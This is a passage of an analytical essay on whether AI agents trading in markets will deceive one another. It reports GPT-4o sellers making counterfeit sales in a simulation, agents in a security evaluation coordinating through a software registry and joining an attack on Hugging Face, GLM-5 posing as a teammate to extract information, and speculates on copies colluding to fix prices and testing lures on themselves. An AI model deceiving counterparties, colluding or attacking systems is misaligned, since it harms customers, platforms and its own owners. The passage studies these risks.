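Lei and colleagues' simulated market shows that being copies of the same model does not automatically stop agents from cheating one another. GPT-4o played every buyer and seller, and the sellers still made dozens of counterfeit sales per run when ratings were the only safeguard. The agents may not have realised that they were dealing with copies, so the simulation did not test whether they would favour one another if they knew.

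There is some evidence that AI agents help each other even when they gain nothing by it. Brennan and colleagues recount an incident in the summer of 2026, when about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation turned a shared software registry into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Investigators found that some agents helped others without benefiting themselves. However, nobody tested whether they would act differently if the other agents were replaced with different ones, so they might have helped any program that asked.

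A good experiment would vary whether the other agent is a copy separately from whether a label leads the first agent to believe that it is. Each agent should also work for a different owner and keep only its own profits. If luring fell whenever an agent believed it had met a copy, the label would be causing the drop. If luring fell among real copies that had no label, the agents would have to be recognising one another in some other way.

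If copies did trust one another, other agents would have a reason to pose as copies. In a simulation, GLM-5 has already posed as a teammate to get information from another agent. A model could also test a lure on itself before sending it, and this should work especially well when the target is a copy.

Rival owners are the larger problem. Two shops can rent the same model and tell each copy to maximise its own shop's profit. A copy that refrained from exploiting the other because they are the same model would be failing its owner, who might switch to a more ruthless model. If both copies are sellers, their cooperation could also lead to price fixing at customers' expense.

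Even a family of copies can do best when its members behave differently. In another of Brennan and colleagues' examples, the environment rewards completing the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 per cent, and only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce. If every copy always chooses the task, the family does well in most generations but dies out the first time good conduct is rewarded. The family grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of the copies choose the task and 20 per cent choose good conduct.

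If a market usually rewarded lures but sometimes expelled every agent that used them, this kind of selection would preserve both honest and luring copies. A market that never rewarded lures would eliminate the luring copies. The exact shares depend on the strong assumption that every copy faces the same conditions and that any copy that chooses wrongly leaves no descendants.

### Why lures might stay rare

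People designed most of the known lures. The clearest cases of language-model agents misleading rivals without being asked to come from one simulation, in which the agents played few games and were told to maximise a bank balance. This evidence provides little basis for forecasting how agents will behave in real commerce.

Honest agents can also win, as GPT-5.5 did in the vending competition. A capable agent can make money by finding better suppliers and setting better prices, without the risk of being caught deceiving others.

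Developers have reasons to prevent lures. A company that sells the same model to thousands of businesses has customers on both sides of many trades, so a lure that benefits one customer may harm another. The company can also respond faster than evolution, because it can retrain every copy of the model after one copy falls for a lure, whereas other moths learn nothing when a bolas spider catches one with its glue ball. Lures might therefore appear often but not last long.

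These are good reasons to doubt that unrequested lures will be common, but weaker reasons to expect none. A lure can be profitable in a particular sale, for an agent that can get away with it, even if it isn't the best way to run a business. An honest agent's victory over a whole simulated year is little evidence about that sale. Retraining every copy also takes longer than rewriting a message, and it doesn't help a customer who has already paid.

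People designed most lures, which also supports part of the argument. An owner who wants a lure can ask for one, whatever training does to the model's habits. BazaarBench's agents exploited other traders much more often when instructed to. Premise 3 hardly matters for lures that owners request. Their number will depend mainly on how many owners ask, how many models refuse and how often victims can win compensation.
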